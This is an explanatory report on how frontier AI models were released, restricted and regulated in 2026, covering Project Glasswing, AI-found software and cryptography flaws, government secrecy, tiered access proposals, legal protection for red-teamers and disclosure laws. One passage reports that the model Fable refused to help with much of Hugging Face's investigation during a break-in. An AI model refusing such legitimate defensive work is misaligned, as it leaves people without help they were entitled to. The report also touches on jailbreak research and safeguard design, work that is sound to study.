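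By the end of OpenAI's staged release, outsiders could test every version, though OpenAI never released the training data. More recent staged releases have been much quicker. Moonshot allowed at most eleven days between Kimi K3's launch and the release of its weights, and set that deadline before the British and American institutes had reported any test results.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

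Anthropic used structured access for Claude Mythos Preview, so chosen organisations could use the model without getting its weights. When it announced the model on 7 April 2026, Anthropic named 11 outside partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

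Nolan (2026) reported at the launch that Anthropic was worried about large-scale attacks using AI that same year. According to the announcement that Willison (2026) quoted, Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar abilities soon and wanted to give the software industry time to prepare.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so in Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The newcomers included power, water and telephone companies and healthcare providers, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

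By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic. Outsiders can't check that total while the flaws remain secret. They can check some individual findings, because Anthropic also looks for flaws in open-source software, reports them to the programmers who maintain it, and publishes the details after a set period. On 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629:

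629 / 5,087 ≈ 0.12

Only about one in eight of the reported flaws had a known fix. Some of the reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic. But the figure suggests that defenders are limited more by how fast people can fix flaws than by how fast a model can find them. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights that month, so attackers could download a strong hacking model while thousands of these flaws were, as far as Anthropic knew, still unfixed.

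The number of flaws also doesn't show how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models. An older model might have found many of the same ones if Anthropic and its partners had searched as hard with it. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It couldn't tell how much the model had improved the search for flaws in practice. The UK AI Security Institute's tests also supported Anthropic's account of the model's hacking ability. Most researchers couldn't check either claim directly because they couldn't use the model.

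According to Engadget, Anthropic had said it wouldn't offer these abilities widely until it had "highly robust safeguards". On 9 June, nine weeks after the restricted launch, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

Ordinary users could then test the product, but they couldn't always tell what the underlying model would have done without the safeguards. The safeguards also hindered some defenders. During the July break-in, Fable refused to help with much of Hugging Face's investigation. Organisations that already have trusted access can avoid this problem, so the choice of partners matters even after a general release. The first partners were mostly large companies, and a small company under attack can't wait for the next round of admissions.

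### Two weeks' notice for cryptographers

When a discovery could weaken other people's systems, researchers often tell those people before telling the public, a practice called coordinated disclosure. For example, an Anthropic researcher working with Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the attack later.

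It followed a similar procedure with a more important set of results on lattice cryptography, which hides a secret in a grid with hundreds of dimensions. The grid is easy to navigate with the right key and very hard without it. Two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on lattice cryptography and designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption if anyone builds a large enough one.

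Anthropic sent its lattice cryptography results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November 2026 and published them on 30 November with computer-checked proofs. Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026) that it also showed the results to the US government in advance. The cryptographers belonged to a newly formed panel of 21 experts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). The panel published its verdict on the same day as the papers, so readers had an expert assessment from the start.

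The most prominent result is a quantum attack whose cost grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected as one dimension of the problem, n, increases. Leaving out constants, the cost grows roughly like this:

n^(log₂ n) = 2^((log₂ n)²)

If n rises from 256 to 1,024, this goes from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹⁰⁰, while 2ⁿ goes from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹⁰²⁴. In theory, the slower growth is a large improvement for an attacker.

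In practice, the constants matter a great deal. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking even the weakest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Trying every possible 128-bit key takes 2¹²⁸ steps, which is already hopeless. The standards also keep n fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding more components of that size, so they don't grow in the way that helps the attack most.

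The panel expected someone to improve the attack soon. It recommended continuing the move to the new standards, using their strongest settings where possible, and developing alternatives based on other mathematics. NIST (2026), the US agency responsible for the standards, announced on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards.

The papers and proofs are public, so anyone with the necessary mathematics can check these conclusions, but not how hard Anthropic's model had searched for better attacks. The Cryptography Incident Review Group therefore urged AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break, and how much effort they had put into each. A failed attack on ML-KEM is some evidence that it is secure, but only if people know how serious the attempt was.

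### A warning without the details

Two days after Anthropic published its lattice papers, three US agencies warned that AI companies had found problems in cryptography already in use. They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" but did not say which systems were affected. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects classified networks and breaks codes, urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to the new standards.

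On 3 December a British official told journalists that the warning wasn't about the lattice papers, though many readers had assumed it was (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid and said the centre had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels, but wouldn't name the algorithms.

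On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They plan to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

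The public knows that the weaknesses exist but can't assess them, so experts tried to infer the details from the wording of official documents. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded from the methods listed in the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". But Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance doesn't describe those methods as broken, and that none of them is approved for US national security systems. The NSA might have listed them for that reason alone.

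*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects some reactions from other well-informed people, who disagreed about what to do. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet company that had been briefed, advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA, another widely used method, were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one common elliptic curve was "broken". Cryptographers call a curve broken if an attack on it takes less computation than expected, even if the attack is still impractical.

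Secrecy has some value here. People can't replace the cryptography in millions of devices in a few weeks, and spies who are already storing encrypted messages would benefit from a working method. But the warning is an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense, since other researchers learn from it that there is something to find. If Valsorda read the guidance correctly, they also learn roughly where to look. And a bank can't decide which systems to replace first if it doesn't know which are weakest. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush the change and cause failures of their own.

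Even the governments' views are hard to judge from outside. Britain has kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems, while Anthropic and OpenAI are hurrying to finish in 2027. This may only be because software companies can move faster than power stations, but outsiders can't rule out that either Britain or the companies have misjudged the danger.

It is also unclear how much the government is controlling the research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that the administration had asked the companies to pause this work and that it wasn't clear whether all of them had. Two days later, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA disputed the reports of a requested pause. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA had already shut the research down and wanted a "first look" at future findings. The possible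 rules also include security clearances for sensitive work and limits on commercial users, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

If the government requires clearances, it could shut out many of the academics best able to check the findings, especially foreign ones. A panel like the one that assessed the lattice papers could be a compromise. Its members could study the unpublished work in confidence and tell the public which systems to replace first, without describing the attack.

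### Matching access to risk

All these developers decided for themselves how much to release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, which they posted to arXiv in February 2026, propose common standards that would tie a model's openness to its tested risks. They don't number the tiers or set exact thresholds, but they describe four levels of access:

- **Open download:** Most models would remain available to everyone.
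- **Verified download:** Only approved researchers could download the weights of a riskier model with clear scientific value.
- **Sandbox:** Researchers could run experiments on a model in a controlled environment without getting its weights.
- **No release:** Developers would withhold a model that they couldn't release safely at any level.

Government AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biology would help develop the tests and thresholds. For verified downloads, the proposal cites medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give personal health data only to researchers who apply and agree to protect it.

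Verified downloads are the weakest of the four. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Suppose 500 researchers have a copy, and each has a 0.5 percent chance per year of leaking it or losing it to a thief. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is:

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92

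Like a medical database, a model can leak, but a leaked model can also help strangers do harm. Sandboxes avoid this problem by keeping the weights on the host's machines. But the host has to pay for the computing, and a host that is also the developer can see what the researchers are looking for and end their access.

National borders are a bigger obstacle. Someone in a country with strict rules can download a model released in a country with none. If ten countries share the same thresholds and an eleventh doesn't, the eleventh can decide for everybody, much as the most optimistic developer does in the unilateralist's curse. Licences don't solve this either. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese researchers had used Meta's models for military purposes even though Meta's licence forbade it.

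Different standards also put careful developers at a disadvantage. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests, including its worst-case study. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable open models without presenting comparable tests. The delay may have improved OpenAI's own decision, but it did little to limit what people could download.

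Özcan and colleagues hope that safety institutes in different countries will agree on shared tests, though they concede that the institutes have different priorities. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 shows that cooperation is possible. But that model came from China, and neither institute had authority over its release. Buyers and governments could still use shared tests to learn what a model can do, even if the tests can't keep it off the internet.

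### Protection for outside researchers

Most researchers will never join a programme like Glasswing. They test commercial models through ordinary accounts, whose terms of use often forbid attempts to get around safeguards. A researcher who studies jailbreaks without permission can lose their account and might face a lawsuit.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for evaluating or red teaming AI systems, as long as the researchers act in good faith and report what they find responsibly. They suggested that independent organisations such as universities could help decide who qualifies, to stop criminals from claiming to be researchers. Companies would also have to explain suspensions and hear appeals.

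The second promise probably matters more day to day, because a company can close an account in seconds without going to court. It could also affect which findings become public, since someone who expects to lose access after publishing an embarrassing result has a reason not to publish it.

Some of this protection now exists in Europe. The EU has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, and companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models and not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain conditions. Each company still decides which applicants are suitable.

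Legal protection alone doesn't give researchers deeper access to a model, but a sandbox could. Outsiders could have used one to amplify the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o itself without having the weights, and METR's investigators could have used one to test how often the main model behind the Hugging Face attack would repeat it.

### What the law requires

Companies can change or end any of these arrangements that the law does not require. The table separates what several governments require companies to publish from what those governments collect for themselves.

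| Measure | What companies must publish | What goes only to officials | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary of the training content | Technical documents on request; serious incidents for the riskiest models | Duties apply since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Serious safety incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | In force since January 2026 |
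| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Serious safety incidents, within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No known requirement | Early access to new models | In use, but officially voluntary |
| China's draft export controls | No known requirement | Registrations and licence applications | Draft, with registration already required |

Under the EU AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe must document how it trained and tested the model, and give the documents to the authorities on request. It must also give businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on sale when the duties began.

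Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the documents for the authorities or for other businesses. To qualify, they have to publish the model's weights and information about its design, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

The exemption makes some sense, because anyone can examine downloaded weights, whereas the training data would otherwise stay hidden. But the documents it waives also cover the training method and the computing power used, which nobody can determine from the weights. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose what the law calls systemic risk, which the EU presumes when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents,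 whether or not the weights are public.

California's SB 53 does not exempt open models. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new model above the threshold, summarising their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. They may redact trade secrets and details whose publication would endanger security, but must explain in general terms what they removed.

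A California law requires frontier AI developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state also receives regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. The incident reports and risk summaries are not made public, but the state will publish anonymised summaries of the incident reports. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers.

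The public reports resemble the system cards that large companies already publish, so SB 53 mainly requires those companies to continue. It does not give outsiders a way to check what a company writes. The threshold also leaves gaps, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it, according to figures Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed in December. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, but companies there will have only 72 hours to report an incident.

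The US government's arrangements are much less public. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

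Officials may learn a lot about a model this way, but the public doesn't learn what they tested or why they objected. VandeHei reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and that the NSA examines such models more thoroughly than people knew. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Independent researchers therefore can't tell whether the government delayed a model because of a dangerous ability, a faulty test or a political dispute. Members of Congress have proposed three major bills that would give federal testing of advanced models a legal basis, but none had become law by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

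On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies that would be subject to export controls, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but not to serve foreign users through a website or an API. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process.

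China's planned export controls would probably leave models like Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are already online, available. Their successors might need a licence before anyone outside China could download them, depending on how the commerce ministry words its final list of controlled technologies. Until that list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*. One of the ministry's stated aims is to prevent misuse, so it could in principle hold back a dangerous model before the weights are public.
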